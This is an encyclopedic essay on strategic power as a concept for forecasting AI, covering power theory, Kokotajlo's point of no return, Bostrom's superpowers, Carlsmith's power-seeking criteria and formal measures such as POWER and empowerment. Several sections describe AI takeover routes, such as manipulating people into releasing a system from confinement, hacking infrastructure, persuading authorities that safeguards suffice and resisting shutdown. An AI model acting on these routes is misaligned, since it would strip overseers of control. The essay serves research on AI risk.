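# General-purpose strategic power as a concept for forecasting AI trajectories

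## What strategic power is and why forecasters want a measure of it

Strategic power is an actor's capacity, in its actual situation, to steer outcomes toward its goals across many domains. Historians and political scientists have long looked for something like it in statesmen, generals and heads of firms. Some people who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop now want to watch for it in AI systems. They doubt that the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a jump in economic growth, will come at the same time that AI systems could begin to decide what happens in place of people.

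Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York for about four decades, had a great deal of strategic power. He never won an election, but he got bridges, parks, expressways, housing projects and hydroelectric dams built roughly where he wanted them, sometimes over a mayor's objections. His power came partly from his skill at drafting bills, which legislators passed before they noticed how much authority the bills gave him. It also came from resources, since tolls from the Triborough Bridge brought in money that no legislature had to vote on, and from position, since he held as many as twelve public offices at once. In March 1968 the governor, Nelson Rockefeller, merged the bridge authority into a new transport agency, and Moses lost his chairmanship and control of the tolls. He could presumably still draft bills as well as before, but most of his power was gone.

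The same split works for an AI system. Strategic skill is its ability to model the world and the people in it, persuade, plan, and adapt when a plan fails. Resources are money, computing power, equipment, staff and other means it can use. Position covers access (such as being able to send e-mail or change the code on a company's servers), legal standing, relationships and authority. Position determines what the system can affect with its skill and resources.

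### An ability that may go unused

Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938) defines power as the production of intended effects, so an actor who achieves many of them has more power than one who achieves few. Read strictly, this definition leaves out an actor who could have got its way but never tried. The later theorists Peter Morriss and Steven Lukes include such actors by treating power as a disposition, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody has dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) discusses their views alongside competing ones. The dispositional view matters to forecasters because an AI system that has never sought influence may still be able to get it, and its past conduct would not reveal that ability.

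Morriss distinguishes ability from what he calls ableness. As Pansardi (2012) explains in *Power to and power over*, a person's ability covers every outcome they could bring about if certain conditions held, while their ableness covers only what they can bring about under the conditions that do hold. After 1968, Moses kept much of his ability but little of his ableness. Strategic power is a kind of ableness because its definition refers to the actor's actual situation. Strategic skill is closer to ability. A test that gives an AI system a simulated company to run would measure the system's skill, but would not establish how much power it has in the world.

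Morriss calls the reduction of power to resources the vehicle fallacy. Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if resources are measured relative to what others hold, because how much power a sum of money confers depends on how much everyone else has. He concludes that strategic considerations belong in the concept of power itself. On his account, forecasters can learn little about an AI system's power by counting the chips or dollars it commands unless they also know what its rivals command.

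### Power to and power over

So far, power has meant *power to*, the ability to bring about outcomes. Political scientists have more often studied *power over*, the ability to make other agents act as one wishes. Under the best-known definition, which Robert Dahl gave in 1957, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Theorists disagree about how the two are related. Some treat *power over* as a kind of *power to* (the capacity to impose one's will), others treat them as separate concepts, and Pansardi holds that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power.

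Even if that dispute is left open, confusing the two senses can lead to serious mistakes. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, examines an argument that confuses them. It holds that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that people will therefore lose power. The first premise usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate goals, such as gaining power, are useful for most final goals. Money, for example, helps with nearly any project, so a system with nearly any project has a reason to acquire it. This thesis is about power to do things, but the second premise is true only of power over others, and in Bales's view only of the illegitimate kind, which he calls domination. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do many things, and so do the patients. Even power over others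 need not leave anyone worse off. A good basketball coach directs the players' training with their consent and to their benefit, without disempowering them.

Besides domination, Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of his cases, people keep most of the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy as they please, so humanity has no say in most of what happens.

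An AI system's power to do things could still bring about any of these losses if the system took scarce resources that people need, used what it has to gain power over them, or remade the world in ways that suit people badly. Bales argues that each route needs further premises, and that much depends on whether a system's goals are "broadly-scoped", meaning that they extend over long times and large scales. A system asked for advice on one stock trade has little reason to seek control of civilisation, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might. The route through control of people also requires that force serve the system better than trade, and that the system fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is capable enough to control people but not so capable that human labour and resistance no longer matter to it. He finds the existing arguments for the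 strongest of these premises speculative and leaves open how likely radical disempowerment is.

This limits what forecasters could learn from any measure of strategic power. They could infer from a high value what an AI system can bring about, but not whether people would be worse off. That depends on the system's goals and on what it would gain by working against people.

### The date that matters

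Forecasters mostly date AI progress by measures other than strategic power. In a report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used "AGI" to mean AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. Ajeya Cotra thinks of "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

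None of these marks the time at which control of events could change hands. The AGI bar is too high in one respect, because a system could be hopeless at many cognitive tasks and still outmanoeuvre people in politics or business. In another respect it is too low, since a system could clear it while shut off from anything it might influence. (This mismatch is why Weinstein-Raun, in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes skill at real-world strategy as the milestone instead.)

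Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), proposed that forecasters try to predict the point of no return rather than the day on which AI systems take political control. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer change where AI development leads. In his examples, it comes before any AI system holds political power. In one, a laboratory still has a superhuman agent safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who will not listen to warnings are about to release their own. In another, weak and narrow AI systems earn so much money that no political coalition can slow them down. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

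Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over years, and that the decline may have already begun. The point of no return can also come at different times for different actors. A government may still be able to cut the power to a data centre long after a campaign group has lost all influence, so anyone who names a date has to specify whose options count.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Could economic growth serve as a stand-in? Many forecasters had reasoned that if AI is going to transform the world, output should speed up first, and that slow growth today means there is time. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) Kokotajlo argued that this inference is weak. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities. Each has to wait for the capabilities that can produce it, and then for those capabilities to do their work. One can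 write this as a pair of sums:

- date of faster growth = date of the growth-producing capabilities + the lag before they show in output
- date of the point of no return = date of the capabilities that bring it about + the lag before they do so

Growth is a good stand-in only if the two totals are close, and there is no obvious reason they would be. Anyone who infers one date from the other needs to show that both the capabilities and the lags match. Cotra's definition removes one of the four terms because it assumes people already use the software wherever that is profitable. But it still ties the milestone to the capabilities that raise output, which may differ from those that win control.

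Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come before the economic growth. Skill at politics or war might be easier to build than whatever it takes to speed up a whole economy. AI also has to cost less than workers to replace them on a large scale, whereas a political faction could find it worthwhile to pay a million dollars a day for a single system as its hidden strategist. Economic change also takes time, because new products need designs, tests and factories, and established firms obstruct them. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates a similar lag between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts less than ten.

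A hostile system might only need to persuade the authorities that existing safeguards were good enough and that the people asking for more were paranoid. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at predicting what people will do. At that price it has little effect on the economy, but it overcomes its opponents through persuasion, and the point of no return passes while economic growth still looks modest.

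Kokotajlo also offers a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. This precedent is the weakest part of the case. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter cited population growth of 0.18 per cent a year for 1700 and 0.41 per cent for 1820, and took this as a sign that things were already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but he thought most of his points still held. Christiano was not persuaded either. He expected AI products to have development cycles short enough for firms to deploy them, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before much better systems arrived.

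The two sums show that growth is a noisy guide to the point of no return. Christiano's reply does not remove the noise, since it rests on one particular guess about the lags. The claim that the point of no return will *probably* come before faster growth is less certain, because it depends on how likely certain scenarios are. Kokotajlo writes that it could come at the same time as faster growth or years later.

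### What a useful concept has to do

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied another marker, the decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that this depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might give no advantage now. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because a system might wreck civilisation and itself along with it. Strategic power comes in degrees, and a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme. The point of no return can pass while no actor is near that extreme, as in Kokotajlo's story about persuasion tools, so a forecaster who waits for an actor that could dominate the world may wait too long.

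Whether strategic power is a better marker depends on three things. The first is whether it can be defined closely enough that two people looking at the same system would agree on what would count as more of it. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, gives one precise definition, in which an actor has power to the degree that its own action narrows the range of outcomes. But a man with a grenade narrows the range of outcomes in a room without getting anything he wants. Including the actor's goals in the definition brings back a problem that Russell identified. If two artists both want to paint well and grow rich, and one only paints well while the other only grows rich, Russell found no way to say which has more power. This would be less of a problem if power were fungible, that is, if the rich artist could easily turn money into good pictures.

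Strategic power also has to be measurable before a struggle is decided, while people can still act. Because power may go unused, forecasters need to assess what AI systems could do with the access and resources they have or will soon get, not only what they have done so far.

To be useful to forecasters, the concept must also predict who gains influence better than other indicators do in cases where they diverge. If strategic power always rose in step with scores on general capability tests or with economic output, forecasters could keep using those instead.

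## The view that skill at real-world strategy is the milestone to forecast

Some forecasters who want to know when AI agents could take control of events away from people think they should predict when agents will gain the abilities needed to do it. Ben Weinstein-Raun argues in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that the usual milestones, such as AGI and superintelligence, are deliberately neutral about which abilities those are. He suggests watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that outdo "the best groups of humans" at strategic action in the real world.

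Weinstein-Raun claims that existential risk from AI agents (the risk that they destroy humanity's long-term potential) will arrive no sooner than agents that match people at strategy, and probably soon after them. Whoever builds such agents must either give them goals compatible with human interests or limit what they can do, which requires an increasingly accurate understanding of their abilities. He would say that humanity had lost on the day someone built such an agent without doing either. People might live on for a while, but they would be "more like pawns than players", and once the agents had built machines to replace human hands, people would probably lack the resources to survive. That day is a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, because it comes before any visible takeover.

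Weinstein-Raun's claim that risk will come no sooner than strategically superhuman agents covers only risks from agents. Kokotajlo's story about persuasion tools describes a danger in which no AI agent is good at strategy. The story doesn't refute the claim, but a forecaster who watched only for strategically superhuman agents would miss that kind of danger.

### What the ability consists of

Weinstein-Raun finds this kind of ability in world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. He says that it is no more a single capability than intelligence is, and that the skills it requires depend on the circumstances. At present he thinks it includes at least these:

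- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, and especially predicting what individuals and groups will do
- social skill, which covers persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and changing the plan as the situation changes

Robert Moses needed all of these skills. To get a bill passed, he had to predict what legislators would overlook and persuade them to vote for it. He also built up offices and toll revenue that he could use for years. With prediction alone, he would have made a good political analyst, but he could not have gotten bridges built.

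An agent with these skills can do without most others. Weinstein-Raun's example is a system that is worse than people at physically solving a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade a person to do it. Waiting for AGI could therefore mean waiting too long. Strategic skill is harder to hire, since an agent that judges people badly will probably choose its advisers badly.

Being extremely good at one lucrative task is not enough. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of a Bostrom chapter for an online reading group, one reader worried about an AI system that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets permanently before letting one actor dominate them that much. A system good at strategy would presumably have foreseen this and stopped earlier, or made allies first.

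Weinstein-Raun agrees that a system better than the best human in every domain would be strategically superhuman by definition. But some of the other abilities it would need may be harder to build than strategic ones, so the strategic milestone could come first. Weinstein-Raun also mentions a way the milestone could come later than some people expect, but doesn't find it plausible. AI systems that were rapidly improving their own successors would have little time to interact with people, so they would have to learn about people almost entirely from existing data, which might not be enough to make them superhuman strategists.

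An agent that can make up for a missing ability by getting help is also harder to control, because whoever wants to contain it has to identify and limit every set of abilities that would be enough to escape. Weinstein-Raun is especially afraid of attempts to build automated chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs most obviously require the ability to compete with the best human strategists.

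### Why the agent's situation counts

Weinstein-Raun counts an agent's situation as part of its strategic power. By his definition, an AI system confined to a perfectly simulated world, with no way to affect the real one, has zero strategic power, however well it plays there. An agent running on someone's laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival what the most capable human groups can do. His milestone is therefore a level of strategic power, which requires more than strategic skill.

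He includes the situation because the danger depends on it. An agent's capabilities affect existential risk through the power they give it in that situation, and controls matter because they can limit that power. Cutting off a system's internet access can reduce the risk, as can making it worse at planning.

But this makes the milestone harder to date. A copy of a model that ran a large company could reach it while an identical copy with only a laptop did not. The date would then depend on what people let AI systems do as well as on when laboratories build them.

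Whether the milestone includes an agent's resources and position, or only its skill, also affects the claim that existential risk will follow soon after. An agent that can already outdo the best human groups in its actual situation is, almost by definition, dangerous if its goals conflict with people's, so forecasters who waited for such an agent would get little warning. Watching for strategic skill alone would give them more warning, but they would also have to assume that a highly skilled agent would soon acquire the resources and position to use its skill.

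Weinstein-Raun concedes in his own list of questions that the milestone is as vague as the others. He wants to make it more precise, and elsewhere has considered measuring "steering power" in bits per second, but he thinks it is already closer to the central problem than AGI or superintelligence. He does not specify whether the "best groups of humans" are governments, firms or small teams, which goals the comparison covers, or how to rank an agent that is better at war but worse at coalition building. He also accepts that the human standard changes as people get better tools. Two people could agree that a chess program falls short of the milestone but disagree about an AI system that runs a profitable company.

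### Bostrom's superpowers

Nick Bostrom had already tried to describe AI systems by what they could achieve. If someone found that an AI system had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, nobody would know what it could actually do. He therefore listed tasks that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world, and called an extreme ability at any of them a superpower. *Superintelligence 8* gives the list:

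- intelligence amplification, with which a system could make itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and getting people to release it from confinement
- hacking, for stealing computing power and money or taking over infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance systems or space transport
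- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on influence

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Weinstein-Raun sets a lower bar, since an agent could beat each individual government or company at strategy and still lose to all of them combined.

Bostrom also treats strategizing as just one of six routes. A reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion thought intelligence amplification mattered much more than the rest. Someone replied that a system with superhuman persuasion could get human AI researchers to help improve it. A system with ordinary social skill and a lot of money might do the same, and it could get the money through hacking or useful work. Bostrom similarly says that a system could use strategizing to become the one that human researchers concentrate on improving.

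If these conversions are easy, it matters less which superpower a system starts with, but if they are hard, Weinstein-Raun needs a reason to single out strategy. Bostrom thought a specialised engineering system could conceivably design revolutionary technology, perhaps weapons, without skill in other areas. Such a system would be dangerous in its owners' hands long before it was good at strategy. But Bostrom doubted that it could work in practice, because it would have to understand what its users wanted, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

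Bostrom begins his case for taking superpowers seriously by claiming that humans dominate the Earth because their mental faculties are slightly broader than those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that much larger increases in brain size came before humans and brought no comparable power. By this reasoning, a superintelligent system might gain no more power over people from its intelligence than an elephant gains over mice from its larger brain. Weinstein-Raun's definition partly avoids this objection because it measures agents by what they can bring about, without assuming that intelligence brings power. He still has to assume that AI progress will produce powerful agents.

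### Carlsmith's three properties

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples are science, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
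- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

The last two properties rule out many impressive systems. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, plans, but it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not plan in Carlsmith's sense unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. To be strategically aware, a system must be able to work out, roughly as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or resisted a shutdown. It must also use what it knows when it plans.

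Carlsmith's three properties don't require superhuman skill at strategy. A system that outperformed every human scientist but understood power only as well as an ordinary person would have all three. This matters to forecasters because systems would probably meet Carlsmith's standard before they became superhuman at strategy.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money, that many different agents would find useful in their environment, whatever their objectives. This is a looser notion than strategic power, and it refers to the means an agent might seek, whereas strategic power is the agent's own capacity. But an agent that understands which means are useful for almost anything, and can plan how to get them, is well placed to increase its strategic power.

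### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use more basic categories. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's companion website, they define intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine could be defined as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. They divide this work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about one outcome rather than another). The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate, though neither is much like a human brain.

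They argue that there is essentially one good way to score predictions. Suppose an event happens eight times in ten, and a forecaster's reward is simply the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who honestly says 80 per cent will earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) One who always says 100 per cent will earn 0.8, so the rule rewards false certainty. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the average for a forecaster who says *q* is

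0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

which is highest when *q* is 0.8, so honesty pays best. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately.

Steering has no single scoring rule because agents can steer towards different things. If Alice ends up with a pineapple pizza, whether she has steered well depends on whether she likes pineapple. Two excellent generals may be fighting each other, even though two excellent forecasters with the same information will tend to agree. Steering can still be a general skill, since one can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go.

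This helps show which parts of the ability Weinstein-Raun describes would be easier to test. Testers could score an agent's predictions about people without knowing its goals, but they would need to know or set its goals to judge its long-term plans. The two parts also overlap, since good prediction can require steering, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. For example, a physicist might realise halfway through building an experiment that it needs stronger magnets, and have to change the plan.

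### A threshold, a situation and a number of agents

These writers describe related abilities but disagree about what forecasters should look for. Weinstein-Raun and Carlsmith each set a threshold, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe work that systems can do better or worse, in narrow or broad domains, and name no level at which control would pass to AI. Carlsmith deliberately set his threshold low so that any dangerous system would have to reach it, even if some systems that reached it were harmless. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If he is right, Weinstein-Raun's two timing claims cannot both be strictly true, because the threshold must be low enough that risk comes no sooner than strategically human-level agents, yet high enough that risk follows soon after them. Weinstein-Raun does allow a gap between the agents and the risk, but its length is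 a separate question.

Bostrom also considers another threshold, the abilities an agent would need to eventually take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks and unopposed. According to *Superintelligence 8*, this threshold appears to be low enough that human intelligence would already meet it. So most of the difficulty must come from other agents and from the agent's own mistakes.

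A second disagreement is whether a system's situation counts. Carlsmith says he isn't assuming a system has any particular opportunities to act, and a system that can only answer questions could have all three of his properties. Bostrom's superpowers are also skills, and a system confined to one computer could have them. Both definitions are closer to measuring strategic skill, so they need an account of how a skilled system would escape its confinement or get resources, which Weinstein-Raun includes in the definition itself.

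Bostrom and Carlsmith also picture different numbers of agents. Bostrom's takeover story has a single system, whose unity he thinks would be an advantage. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty might then push out the remaining twenty-five, and the thirty-five might split again. Each member has a reason not to start, since they might be pushed out later. A unified AI agent would not have this problem. Carlsmith is less concerned with one actor dominating the world. He argues that many systems could seek power separately and their combined effect could still be to disempower people. He notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups such as countries and companies, but AI agents could form groups too. An agent weaker than the best human groups could therefore belong to a group of AI agents that was stronger, and a forecaster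 who tested agents one at a time would miss this.

### Would better strategy help much at first?

Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for decision analysis, doubts that good strategy would quickly let AI systems dominate human efforts. Commenting on Weinstein-Raun's post, he imagined making a small agent on his laptop with neither compatible goals nor enforced limits. If he gave it a little money, it would achieve little, and humanity would not have lost. He guessed that agents good at "strategic reasoning" would have only a limited advantage at first, especially because people would be using other AI systems.

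Gooen gives his reasons in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), which is about AI systems that could do the work of strategists, policy analysts and public intellectuals. Conventional wisdom is often good enough to leave little room for better decisions. When leaders decide badly, the cause is often stubbornness or a conflict of interest, and someone they ignored has already recommended the right course. Many companies succeed because they have a monopoly or get a large number of details right. Gooen suggests that a company with 20 per cent better "big picture strategy" might gain only 0.5 per cent in profits. He also notes that Philip Tetlock's research has shown how to forecast much better than most pundits, yet few people use the methods.

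Gooen gives no data for the profit figure, so it only illustrates his view. The forecasting example is better evidence, because it is a real case in which better judgement became available and institutions mostly carried on as before.

Weinstein-Raun replied that his definition is about taking action, so skill at strategic reasoning is not enough to satisfy it. The agent on the laptop doesn't qualify because it lacks the means to compete with the most capable groups of people. His reply also weakens the argument from ignored advice, since an agent that nobody listens to lacks the social skill that the definition requires. On this definition, Gooen's examples are a reason to distrust certain tests, because a system could give excellent answers to questions about business strategy, or forecast better than any human, and still be far from strategically superhuman.

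The reply does not show that the change would be sudden. When another commenter worried that strategic ability might be the last step before AI that could take over the world, Gooen called this kind of view "strategic determinism" and found it too clean. He expects AI systems to improve at different aspects of strategy at different times, with limited benefits from each. A firm whose strategist was 10 per cent better might become 5 per cent more effective a year, and in the meantime systems with poor judgement could make a lot of money from coding or finance. Weinstein-Raun's definition is compatible with this. An agent's ability to act could grow just as slowly as its ability to reason, which might give people years to notice and respond.

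Gooen was not fully persuaded by the reply. He thought even the most strategically capable groups of people are not very powerful without many resources. He agreed that an AI system with better strategy than any human and $10 billion to spend "could do a fair bit of damage", but in his example the system starts with the money.

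## The view that power can be measured without knowing an agent's goals

Yudkowsky and Soares found no single way to score steering because agents steer towards different things. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by averaging over many possible goals or by counting the different futures an agent could choose between. If either method worked, forecasters could measure an AI system's power before anyone knew its goals.

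### States, actions and rewards

Most of these measures use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning (a way of training AI systems with rewards). It describes the world as a set of states and gives the agent a choice of actions in each one. An action moves the world to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function can represent a goal by assigning a number to every state. If the goal is to be in Paris, it could assign 1 to every state in which the agent is there and 0 to the rest. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

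Agents in these models usually care less about later rewards. A reward that comes *n* steps from now counts for γⁿ of its size, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. An agent that received 1 now and at every later step would have a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The optimal value of a state is the largest discounted total that any policy could collect on average from that state.

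### POWER: how well an agent could do on average

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent there could achieve one goal, so they average it over many. With two adjustments, this gives a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions *R* of [*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

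Here *V\** is the optimal value of state *s* under the reward function *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent can reach any of *k* end states in one step and must then stay there forever. Each end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the one with the highest reward, *M*, and collects γ*M* + γ²*M* + …, which adds up to γ*M*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *M*, so POWER is the average of the highest of *k* random draws, which is *k*/(*k* + 1). This is 1/2 for one end state, 3/4 for three and 9/10 for nine. Ninety-nine end states would raise it only to 99/100, because an agent that can choose among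 nine usually has a good one already.

POWER also reflects how often the agent can collect the reward from an outcome. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return immediately. For an agent with γ close to 1, POWER is about 0.58. That is more than the 1/2 it would have with no choice, but less than the 2/3 it would have if it could stay in either state.

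These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. Suppose there are a thousand possible end states and each reward function gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. If an agent can reach *k* of them, its POWER is *k*/1000, so going from nine options to ninety-nine now makes it eleven times as powerful. Researchers can calculate POWER without knowing the agent's goal, but they have to decide which goals to average over and how much weight to give each one.

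POWER is a property of the agent's situation. Two agents in the same situation have the same POWER even if one is much cleverer, because the formula assumes that both would act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption can give odd results. There is a policy under which you would choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with the one the agent would follow for each reward function.

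Their example has five end states, but the agent can reach two of them only by finding two particular actions among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, a newcomer that acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that has learned how to reach the other three end states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. This version is closer to strategic power, since it depends on both the agent's skill and its situation. But using it requires knowing how the agent would behave with each of the goals in the average.

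### Empowerment: how many futures an agent can select

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that involves no rewards. It treats the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions as the messages sent and the later state of the world as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits the agent's actions could carry into the later state. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely outcomes.

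In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. At the junction with *k* end states it is log₂ *k*, which is 0 bits for one end state, about 1.6 for three and about 3.2 for nine. Chance usually lowers it. An agent with two buttons that each flip the same coin has zero empowerment, because nobody could tell from the result which button it pressed.

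Each doubling of the number of end states adds one bit of empowerment, whereas POWER with random rewards barely rises after the first few dozen. An AI system that gains new options can therefore become much more powerful by one measure and hardly more powerful by the other. Empowerment also gives every difference between states equal weight, so an agent that can select any of a thousand wallpapers has more empowerment than one that can decide whether a city has electricity.

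Turner and colleagues object that empowerment can depend on how many steps ahead researchers choose to look. In one of their examples, it changes with whether that number is odd or even. In another, two states have the same empowerment even though only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate outcome independently of the final one. That state has higher POWER under most sets of goals. Turner and colleagues accept that one could probably adjust empowerment to handle these cases.

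### Steering power in bits per second

Weinstein-Raun has also tried to measure control over the world as a rate. In *Biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s* (2025), he considers an agent that makes one yes-or-no choice each second. He reasons that the agent, however smart, can at best halve the range of possible worlds each second by choosing the half it prefers.

He then applies this to people. Most estimates of how much information a person can process are around 10 bits per second, and the highest, from image recognition, are around 50. At 50 bits each, 8 billion people would have at most 400 gigabits per second, even if all their choices were independent and served a single purpose. He has also given a limit of 500 gigabits, by rounding the population up to 10 billion. At 10 bits each, 8 billion people would have only 80 gigabits per second. He hoped that such a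 number might support a claim like "people cannot stay in meaningful control if an unaligned AI agent has more steering power than humanity".

A choice with few bits can have large effects, and one with many bits can have small effects. A president deciding whether to launch a missile makes a one-bit choice, while someone typing random digits at 10 bits per second for a minute makes 600 bits' worth of choices with little effect. Nate Soares raised a similar objection with the example of a programmer who writes a superintelligent AI system that will serve whoever presses its "go" button. Pressing the button takes very little information but sets off an unlimited amount of action on that person's behalf. Weinstein-Raun conceded that his claim about halving the range of worlds was not quite right.

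A count of the president's own bits omits the president's position, which lets them use the enormous number of choices that engineers and officials made when they designed the missile and picked its targets. The measure is therefore still inadequate for forecasters, even if the president only sets those earlier choices in motion.

The limit of 400 gigabits per second is also hard to interpret. One reader asked what task would require more, and whether the limit was even small, since it would let humanity pick one of 2^400,000,000,000 possibilities every second. For machines, an upper limit based on output is even less informative. An ordinary network connection can carry a gigabit per second, as much as 20 million people at 50 bits per second each, whether the computer using it is running a military campaign or streaming films.

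### Counting the goals a person can attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want AI systems to protect and increase human power, so they need a measure that depends on what people can really do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build one in four steps:

1. List the goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching any state in the set.
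2. Model how the person would act for each goal. They act partly from habit and partly by choosing what looks best, with some mistakes. They also have beliefs about what others will do, which may be wrong, and they allow for the worst that the AI system could do within the commitments it has made.
3. Calculate the probability *V* that this behaviour would attain the goal, given what other people and the AI system are likely to do.
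4. Raise each probability to a power ζ (zeta), add up the results and take the logarithm.

The person's power, in bits, is then log₂ Σ *V*^ζ. A person who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 to give more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If ζ is 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses can attain each of four possible results with probability one half, and so has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

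In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a simpler version that also discounts goals the person can only attain later. They derive the formula for combining a person's goals from a set of conditions. For example, adding an unattainable goal must not change the person's power, and their total power in two unconnected situations must be the sum of their power in each. Anyone who accepts all the conditions must accept a formula of this form, but must still decide which goals to include.

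The findings of the 2026 paper are mathematical propositions about simple imaginary situations, not experiments with people or real AI systems. One proposition is about how many options an AI system should offer a person who sometimes chooses badly. The table below shows a case in which the person is about twenty times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. (I.e. the parameter for their rationality is 3, while ζ is 2 and there is no discounting.)

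| Options | Chance of getting the one they want | Empowerment | Power by Heitzig and Potham's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the number of options grows, but by Heitzig and Potham's formula the person's power peaks at about nineteen options and is lower with a hundred than with five. This suggests that more options don't always help an agent that isn't skilled enough to use them.

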